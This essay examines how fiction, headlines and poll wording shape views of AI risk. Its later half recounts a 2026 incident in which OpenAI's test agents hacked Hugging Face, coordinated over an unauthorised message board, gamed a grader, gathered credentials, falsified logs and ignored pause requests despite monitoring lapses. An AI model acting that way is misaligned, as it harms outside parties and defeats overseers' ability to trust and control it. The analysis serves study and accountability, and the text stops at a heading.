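People who worry about rogue AI are often told they have watched too many films, while those who worry about biased algorithms and lost jobs complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Both complaints depend on the idea that stories and wording change what people believe, and researchers have tested parts of it.

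The complaints treat three claims as one: that fiction changes what people fear, that it changes what officials do, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Surveys and experiments measure public fear fairly well, but they are much less useful for finding out why a president signed an order. That requires memoirs, drafts and interviews.

### Fear

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) presents the conclusions of four workshops on stories about AI, which Britain's Royal Society and a Cambridge research centre held in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 researchers, journalists, politicians and others. In the English-speaking West, popular stories usually give intelligent machines human bodies and end in either paradise or disaster. This is partly because films need actors, a perfect world makes a dull plot, and studios pay for films that resemble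 earlier successes. Journalists in a hurry reuse the same few pictures. Many British outlets illustrate articles on AI safety with the Terminator, while the usual picture in Japan is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat.

The workshop participants feared that such stories could lead to bad regulation, misdirect research money and overshadow problems such as bias and privacy. These are the opinions of experts, some of whom had lived through the public arguments over nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but nobody at the workshops measured how such stories affect people.

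For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people online, in a sample weighted to represent the British population. They asked everyone who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 people who answered, 42 percent gave a plausible description, such as computers that learn or make decisions, and 25 percent mentioned robots. Some just wrote "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 people mentioned fiction, two of whom named *The Terminator*.

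The respondents then rated eight statements about what AI might do, five of which are in the table. "Concerned" means a score of 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited.

| AI might... | Had heard this | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant on machines and replace humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
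| Make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Please people so well that they prefer its company | 20% | 51% | 18% |

A team led by Stephen Cave filed the statement about powerful computers under "uprising", although its wording doesn't mention a revolt.

Someone could agree with the statement after losing to a chess program. The 45 percent who were concerned may have been thinking of a rogue AI like Skynet, or of an algorithm that rejects loan applications.

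In a survey by Cave and colleagues, 39 percent of people in the lower social grades had heard that computers might become more powerful than people, compared with 47 percent in the higher grades. This surprised the researchers, who expected tabloids to have spread the idea, since they often put Terminator pictures even on harmless AI news. The finding counts against a simple explanation based on films and newspapers, but a one-time survey cannot show where a belief came from, and people rarely remember. Someone who pictures AI as a metal man may well have got the image from a film without thinking to mention it.

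### "Killer robots"

Autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a human decision, are a better test because campaigners for a treaty against them call them "killer robots", a name from science fiction. Opponents accuse the campaigners of scaremongering.

*Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013), a University of Massachusetts survey of Americans, described the campaign to some respondents as "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and to others as "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Overall, 53 percent supported the campaign, 19 percent opposed it and 28 percent were unsure. The political scientist Charli Carpenter reported that the name made no difference and said campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

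Carpenter and a colleague, Kevin Young, followed this with a larger study, published in 2018, which they summarised for the politics site Good Authority. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and television series, several about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first group had science fiction freshly in mind when giving their views. They also tested the "killer robots" label again.

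Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted fans. Young and Carpenter call the effect on fans strong. They conclude that most Americans dislike these weapons because of the weapons themselves.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the experiment allows. With two groups of 500 people and opinion split about evenly, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly

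1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.06

or 6 percentage points. The reminder could have moved opinion by three points without the researchers being able to tell. The finding about fans has the opposite weakness, since researchers who look at enough subgroups will sometimes find an effect by luck. Fans also differ from other people in ways that have nothing to do with films.

A bigger difficulty is that everyone in the sample was already familiar with the idea of killer robots. Even people who never saw *The Terminator* know roughly what happens in it. Young and Carpenter tested whether one more mention of science fiction adds to people's fear, but they could not test whether decades of such films had created that fear. That would require a comparison group who had grown up without them.

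Fiction can change political attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), published in *Perspectives on Politics*, reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not make people trust politics less, although most critics of the genre would have predicted that. Films about machines might similarly leave viewers no more afraid of AI but more willing to accept drastic measures against it. Experiments that measure only fear would miss this effect.

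### Two presidents at the cinema

The best-known story about fiction and officials concerns *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, thinking he is playing a game. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey investigated and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of government communications and computers.

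Reagan's question does seem to have set people to work, but the policy began before the film. The directive replaced one that Jimmy Carter had issued in 1977 on protecting telecommunications. Engineers, including Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, had been warning about break-ins since the 1960s, but their papers had little effect. Kaplan reports that the film's writers consulted Ware about whether their plot was plausible, so an expert's warning reached the president through the film.

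Directive 145 also did not address the greater danger in *WarGames*, a computer that cannot tell a simulation from a war and tries to launch the missiles by itself. The directive is about foreign spies, terrorists and criminals getting into government systems. Reagan's officials acted only on the part of the plot that matched a problem they already had.

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Joe Biden watched the film at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. When Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, Reed told the Associated Press that if the president had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

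Reed did not say that the film led to the order, though many people have retold the story that way. In the same interview he described Biden's alarm at fake images of himself and at software that can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. The White House was also working on AI before the film opened in July 2023. It had published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022 and met the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023. Much of the order covered subjects the film is not about, such as discrimination and privacy. The requirement that developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government is closer to the film's plot, but researchers and companies had been discussing such tests for months.

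Other examples have similar problems. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Reynolds (2023) cites work showing that science fiction shaped how policymakers understood Cold War security, and mentions the link between *Star Wars* and Reagan's missile defence plan. But critics gave the plan the film's name after Reagan had announced it, to make it sound foolish, and the plan went ahead anyway.

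Researchers have to watch policy being made to establish more than this. Carpenter tried this for *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* (2016) by interviewing campaigners on autonomous weapons and attending their events. The work is slow, and people may not be able to say what influenced them. On the present evidence, a film can prompt a president to ask a question, which people who have worked on the problem for years then answer.

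### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The claim that stories about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms has had the most careful test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

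One group of participants read five headlines, with opening sentences, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about its present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that no group's headlines would be more lurid than another's. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

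The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
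| Capability, 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It needs adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold of 0.05 about three would look significant by chance even if all were false. Only one figure in the table suggests distraction, the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. Its adjusted P is just above the threshold, and the drop did not recur in the larger third experiment.

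Reading about extinction does not seem to make ordinary people care less about bias or misinformation. Participants also considered those harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. They saw five headlines once, so the experiments don't show how years of such headlines would affect people. The participants came from an online panel that was balanced by ideology and sex but was not a random sample of the public.

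The more serious limit is that a rating scale doesn't force participants to choose between risks. A participant can give both bias and extinction a 9, but a legislative committee with time for ten hearings on AI has eight left for everything else if it spends two on extinction, even if every member is as worried about bias as before. A foundation dividing up a fixed sum faces the same trade-off. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts the result for individuals but leaves the question open for funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

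On the other hand, the committee might not have held ten hearings on AI without the talk of extinction. Finding out would require counting hearings, grants and regulators' staff, and then separating the effect of extinction talk from that of ChatGPT, which was released just before it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the same difficulty with the related claim that talk of extinction promotes investment in AI. ChatGPT could have increased both the investment and the worry, without either causing the other. The paper concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms. But it also points to agreements by which OpenAI restricted discussion of all kinds of harm, which would be odd if the company were using extinction to distract from present harms.

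Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction does not hold people's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. If they are right, extinction holds public attention less well than other concerns, which fits the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected but has no bearing on how large the risk is.

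### What pollsters asked in autumn 2026

By September 2026 rogue AI agents were in the news, and several pollsters asked Americans about them. The fullest results are in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) came out the same month. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported the results of an AP-NORC Center poll. The table quotes the wording each organisation used when it published its results.

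| Poll | Wording | Result | Meaning it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Rogue AI |
| Quinnipiac | Companies should have to meet "independent safety standards", even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose | Product |
| Quinnipiac | More concerned about AI "being used by humans" to harm humanity, or about "autonomous AI agents" doing so | 52% humans, 33% agents | Misuse against rogue AI |
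| CBS News | AI models "will act on their own to harm people" | Most worry about this | Rogue AI |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% agree | None in particular |
| YouGov | The risks of AI are "very serious" | 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans | None in particular |

The 73 percent in Quinnipiac's headline is easy to overinterpret. The words "could potentially" let respondents express concern about something they didn't expect to happen, much as most homeowners are concerned about a house fire. The figure also combines 38 percent who were very concerned with 35 percent who were only somewhat concerned. Another September poll used blunter language, and about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

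When the Quinnipiac University Poll made people choose, only a third were more worried about autonomous agents than about people using AI to do harm. This is consistent with the 73 percent. A person can fear for human survival because of what a government or a terrorist might do with AI, and people asked about a single danger have no reason to weigh it against others. But a newspaper could use the same poll to report either that Americans fear rogue machines or that they mostly fear people who misuse AI.

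The choice also left out accidents. Neither answer suits someone whose main worry is a hospital system that gives the wrong dose because three people each assumed another had checked it. Two percent volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity, and 12 percent gave no opinion. Some of that 12 percent may have wanted an answer the pollsters didn't offer.

The question about standards has the opposite problem, because people with very different concerns can agree with it. "Independent safety standards" sounds like the rules for car seats, and could win support from a parent worried about chatbots, an engineer who wants AI companies to work like airlines, or someone afraid of extinction. The 86 percent support is good evidence that Americans want somebody other than the companies to check AI, especially as 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, but it is weak evidence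 for any particular standard. A senator could cite it equally well to support age checks or limits on training powerful models.

"Too fast" and "very serious" are even vaguer because they do not specify a danger. Respondents could have been thinking of their jobs, their electricity bills or the end of the world. The party gap in the YouGov results may mean that Democrats and Republicans disagree about the same risks, or that they had different risks in mind.

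Comparing these polls cannot measure the effect of wording exactly, because they also differed in their samples, dates and answer options. An exact measure requires asking similar groups of people the same question with one phrase changed, as the 2013 survey on autonomous weapons did. Timing may matter less than expected. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, even though AI agents had broken into Hugging Face between the two polls.

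None of these questions shows what people think "AI safety" means, because each either named a danger or left it unspecified. Cave and colleagues came closer when they asked people to describe AI to a friend, but they didn't ask about its safety. A pollster could ask half of a sample to describe "AI safety" to a friend before asking about safety standards. The answers would show how many people think of products, accidents or rogue machines, and whether those groups support the same standards.

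### Stories as training data

Language models are also trained on stories about AI, including those about HAL and Skynet, and on research papers predicting that AI systems will deceive people. If a model learns from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, the warnings could help cause the behavior they describe. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four small language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including evil machines from science fiction. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems in difficult situations behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

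The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one situation, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not in a second set, which tested whether the effect would spread.

| What the model read | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, other situations |
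|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples had a small effect that did not spread to the other situations. A model guessing between the two options would choose badly half the time, so 51 percent is about chance. The good examples had a much larger effect and worked better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because many of the good documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, while a model trained on almost no text about AI has seen no examples of that choice.

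Before releasing a model, developers train it further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. The researchers put all four models through a simple version of this training. Afterwards, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because further training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to recognise. Bad examples added only near the end of the original training could have a more lasting effect. The benefit of good examples remained after the further training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text.

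The experiment cannot show how much fiction is to blame, because the artificial documents included news articles, textbook chapters and research papers as well as science fiction and film plots, and the filter removed sober discussion of AI as well as stories about evil robots. Safety researchers' own warnings may matter as much as *The Terminator*. Either way, the practical advice for developers is to add good examples and not worry too much about deleting bad ones. Models trained this way scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across standard tests of ability.

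The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once. They did not use the newer training methods that leading developers rely on. Above all, the models answered multiple-choice questions rather than carrying out tasks. The replayed hacking test with Mythos 5 showed that a model's answers may be a poor guide to what it does.

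## One event described in three ways: the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data for millions of developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this. By November, commentators had called the intrusion a foretaste of Skynet, an industrial accident or a plain case of corporate negligence, relying mostly on the same few documents.

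### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a particular piece of software and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to find out what the models could do without them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some tasks were impossible by mistake.

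OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. But all of them could install software through one internal service, and on 8 July an agent with an impossible task used that service to leave a message for other agents. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and roughly 5 percent came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

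Within four hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right flag for any task. But they concluded from a published paper about the test that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for ways to fool the grader, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the grader worked. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories, but this did not raise their scores.

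OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **26 May** | Agents in training get onto the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using an earlier message board |
| **27 June** | An alert leads staff to the hacking test and its message board. The staff on call advise that they need not stop the test |
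| **5 July** | A second alert shows that agents have taken control of the software service. OpenAI takes it offline and closes the gaps it knows about |
| **7 July** | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| **8 July** | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| **11–13 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it, without knowing whose |
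| **19–20 July** | After a third alert, OpenAI stops the test and connects its agents to the attack |
| **21 July** | OpenAI tells the public |
| **23–29 July** | OpenAI shuts down work on the research model and its relatives, and finds the last running version on 29 July |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

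The public has an outside account of how the agents behaved, but mostly OpenAI's own account of what its staff and managers did. The outside account comes from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days at OpenAI, read the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their reasoning, and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove anything that was not already public. Its safeguards and its handling of the warnings were outside the scope of their investigation.

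### "Skynet Day"

An Associated Press feature, published in Singapore by AsiaOne as *For some, so-called Skynet Day came too close to sci-fi* (2026), called 22 July "Skynet Day". That was the day after OpenAI's announcement, so the name marks when people read the news. Nothing in particular happened at Hugging Face that day. The feature refers to HAL and Frankenstein, but says plainly that the Skynet of the films is not imminent.

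It also quotes Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, telling colleagues to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident". By 2026 a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian and families had sued over suicides linked to chatbots, so Graham must have been using "AI safety" in the narrow sense that insiders have long given it.

The serious case for the rogue-AI reading rests on what the agents wrote and did. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then reminded itself of its goal. Another stopped because it was about to harm a real company's systems, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Some agents deliberately risked failing so that the group could learn how the grader behaved. Others stopped working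 on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, since access is useful for almost any goal.

The agents also found a way to falsify their own records by making a log show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7 percent of the records, and all the ones they saw were small trials. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, because their target was an automated grader. Even so, a person who later relied on a falsified log would be misled.

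But the agents were too divided to fit the description of a united machine enemy. They got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Several read the message board, judged the attack unethical and left. At least one destroyed material to stop the others from moving private data.

People who take this reading seriously usually call the intrusion a warning shot, meaning an event that did limited damage but showed that worse is possible. OpenAI uses the phrase, as do Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien in their memo for policymakers, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

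Newport, a sceptic, objects that getting around restrictions and breaking into servers is exactly what a hacking test asks for, and blames a sloppy company rather than a rogue agent. That explains why the agents had the skill and the inclination to hack, but the test assigned each agent one piece of software, and Hugging Face's servers were not on the list. The earlier episodes are harder still to explain this way. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it could not open because it had no internet access. It tried to break into the software service to get them, though nobody had asked it to hack anything.

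### An industrial accident

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, sees the intrusion as less like a normal cyberattack than an industrial accident that spreads beyond the factory into the neighbourhood. The best evidence for this view is the timeline. One team saw part of the problem in May. In June, other staff found the message board and let the test continue. On 5 July, the leaders of the response did not understand that agents had been using the service to cooperate, so they fixed the flaws they could see and restarted. Their repairs happened to erase the old message board, but the agents had a new one within about a day. Leveson would say that the people in control had a false picture of the system.

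The test was also poorly set up. During the intrusion, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. An agent that has learned never to give up will try increasingly strange things when it cannot succeed honestly. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented the attack. It used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual standing instructions and software.

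A hundredfold improvement is less reassuring than it sounds when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did. If each of N agents has an independent chance p of breaking out, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 10,000 agents has a 1 percent chance of breaking out (both numbers are invented), at least one breakout is practically certain. If each agent's chance falls to 0.01 percent, the chance of at least one breakout is still about 63 percent. A message board also lets one agent's discovery reach all the others within hours. Safeguards that make each agent much safer can therefore leave the group fairly dangerous, which is a good argument for monitoring the group as well.

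OpenAI's account is weakest where the technical report describes the intrusion as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By late September OpenAI had itself notified dozens of outside parties about its models' behaviour online. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI knows it has a problem but considers it mostly prosaic.

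An accident investigator could instead look for a cause in the research model's training. It did part of that training during the weeks when agents had a message board and internet access that they were not supposed to have. OpenAI later found that two habits had become more common over a training run that helped to produce the model: cheating by probing the systems around a task, which training had rewarded, and sending unauthorised messages to other agents. OpenAI thinks these habits may have carried over into July. If they did, an accident in training helped to produce the behaviour that people call rogue.

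### What the company owed its neighbours

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) give the most forceful version of the third reading in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, a summary of their Princeton report on what they call AI model hazards. They define these hazards as conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which a company can be held to account. They count 64 days from the first warning in May to the shutdown of the last version of the model, and argue that an inquiry should begin with what managers decided on those days. They warn that an inquiry that begins with why the model behaved as it did may end up building the company's defence.

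Their timeline makes OpenAI look slightly worse than the record supports. They associate the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages with the alert of 27 June, but those figures describe the message board that agents set up on 8 July. They also leave out that OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 19 and 20 July, days before it shut down the models. Neither error affects their main point that OpenAI's staff knew agents had seized control of an internal system and still restarted the tests two days later.

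This reading also fits existing law most easily. A plaintiff could use the safeguards that OpenAI had but did not use as evidence that a precaution was available and affordable. Because the main model was never on sale, negligence would be a stronger claim than strict product liability. A criminal case would be harder to make. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert and hacker, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only when someone does it knowingly, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

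Officials have used the language of product safety. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its evidence and wrote that the company was unable or unwilling to ensure the safety of its products, according to Gravestein (2026). Nguyen and colleagues list further inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and by the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Alabama's and Montana's announcements call the event a data breach, a term that suggests someone stole customer records.

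Josh Hawley, who had earlier co-sponsored the bill to classify AI systems as products, announced that his Senate subcommittee is also investigating OpenAI over hacking and the "existential risk" of "AI products". Few researchers would combine those phrases, because "existential risk" belongs to debates about extinction and "AI products" to consumer law. The combination makes sense for a politician. Congress and the courts know how to deal with a company that sells something dangerous, and calling the risk existential gives a reason to hold a hearing on it.

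Platformer reports that Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to fight off the attack and turned to Chinese ones, because the American companies had restricted their models' hacking abilities as the Trump administration required. This is awkward for the product reading, because restrictions that make the models harder for criminals to misuse also hindered the victim, while the agents that attacked it were running without them.

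### From "security" to "misalignment"

OpenAI changed its description of the intrusion over the summer. OpenAI (2026) filed its statement of 21 July under "Security" and called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident". The statement said that the agents had been after the test's answers, promised tighter controls and software repairs, and mentioned alignment only in passing. Five weeks later, the company listed four kinds of misalignment that had contributed: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. By September, it said in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the event "primarily as a security issue" and now attributed it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

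The new description covers much more behaviour than the break-ins a security team looks for. It includes cases where a model posts unwanted text on somebody's website without breaking in. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI now counts such posts as a symptom of the same problem and calls them "agent spam".

A problem in what models learn during training is harder to remedy than a flaw in the software service. The company can repair the flaw and carry on, but the next model may have the same training problem. OpenAI paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold. Mowshowitz quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing down because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

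Critics could fairly call the change convenient for OpenAI. Everyone in the field has trouble with misalignment, and OpenAI presents it as a challenge for the whole industry, whereas OpenAI alone decided to restart the tests on 7 July. But the later account is also more damaging in some respects, because OpenAI says in it that its training rewarded the cheating, which goes beyond admitting a containment failure.

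### The quarrel over "rogue"

News outlets were quick to use the word "rogue". On 22 July The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), and the Associated Press feature on Skynet Day used the word repeatedly. In September the AP warned journalists against this kind of language, writing that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand" and that reporters should explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

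Anika Collier Navaroli supports that guidance in *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, published in Columbia Journalism Review. She describes a young relative who got an iPad onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment. Navaroli argues that companies avoid accountability for flaws people designed into their software when they talk about it as if it were human, and that journalists who borrow the language help them. Nguyen and colleagues make the same complaint about investigators. They write that a model's outputs are simply the result of human processes and decisions.

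They are right that the word "rogue" can hide people's responsibility. The sentence "The AI went rogue" mentions no one at OpenAI and leaves out that the staff on call had advised against stopping the test. California's legislators evidently expected defendants to blame an AI's autonomy in court, and have already barred them from doing so.

The Wi-Fi story also supports the other side. The child's parents did not plan the break-in, and a parent who wanted to prevent another would think about the child as well as the password. Similarly, people at OpenAI chose the test and the reward and left out monitors, but no one there chose Hugging Face as a target or proposed falsifying the logs. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the event a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in ways its creators did not intend.

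Human decisions also cannot explain why some agents joined in after reading the message board and others refused, because all of them worked under the same managers and with the same safeguards missing. The cause lies in the models and the messages they read, and anyone who wants fewer agents to join next time has to study it.

Who is responsible is a separate question from how the agents behaved. A farmer who leaves a gate open normally has to pay for the damage his bull does, but the bull's temper still matters because it determines how strong the fence must be. Journalists could avoid most of the trouble by replacing "rogue" with a description of what both the agents and the company did. They could write that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so, after OpenAI had restarted a test that it had reason to distrust.

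### Three investigations

Each reading would send an investigator to different people with different questions.

| | Rogue AI | Accident | Product and corporate duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What to investigate** | Why the agents chose these means, and whether other models would do the same | Why more than six weeks of warnings did not lead anyone to stop the tests for good | What managers knew, and why they left safeguards off |
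| **Whom to hold responsible** | Developers who trained systems they could not predict | Many people, including test designers, staff on call and executives | OpenAI |
| **What to change** | Training, tests of alignment, the pace of development | Monitoring, authority to stop a test, shared incident reports | Penalties, court orders, duties to disclose |

The three descriptions are mostly compatible. The July intrusion would not have happened if OpenAI had stopped the test in June and kept it stopped, or if all the agents had behaved like the ones that walked away. It required both models that were inclined to break out and a company that gave them the opportunity, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other. OpenAI's own list of remedies reflects more than one description, with new training, better monitors and clearer rules about who can halt a run.

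The readings conflict over whether anyone lost control of the agents. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that these agents could not be controlled, while OpenAI says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The events of 20 July support Nguyen and colleagues. Once people were looking, responders took only hours to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 of the folders the agents used for messages. The previous eleven days support OpenAI, because its staff did not know that the new message board existed, and the agents spent part of that time learning to falsify the records that people would check.

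The descriptions also conflict in what they predict about other models and other safeguards. In British replays of another hacking episode, models under identical conditions ranged from never attacking an outsider to doing so in most runs. This suggests that poor management is not the whole explanation, and that a different model might not have done the same in that test. The model is not the whole explanation either, because the standing instructions that ChatGPT uses reduced attacks a hundredfold. Researchers could measure the two contributions by running several models with and without the missing safeguards.

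That would require access that outsiders have no right to. Wijk and colleagues could study the agents only because OpenAI invited them. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine the training data. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Covino and colleagues point out that no federal law requires a company to report such incidents, or even to disclose that it has a model like this one. State attorneys general can demand documents about the decision of 7 July, and California's has already issued a subpoena.

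## How governments have used and dropped the word

Fifteen state attorneys general responded to the Hugging Face intrusion by questioning the safety of OpenAI's products, although most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Officials tend to fit the word "safety" to the powers they already have. When governments have had to define AI safety in writing, they have listed very different harms. In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of institutes they had founded less than two years earlier.

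### Five official texts

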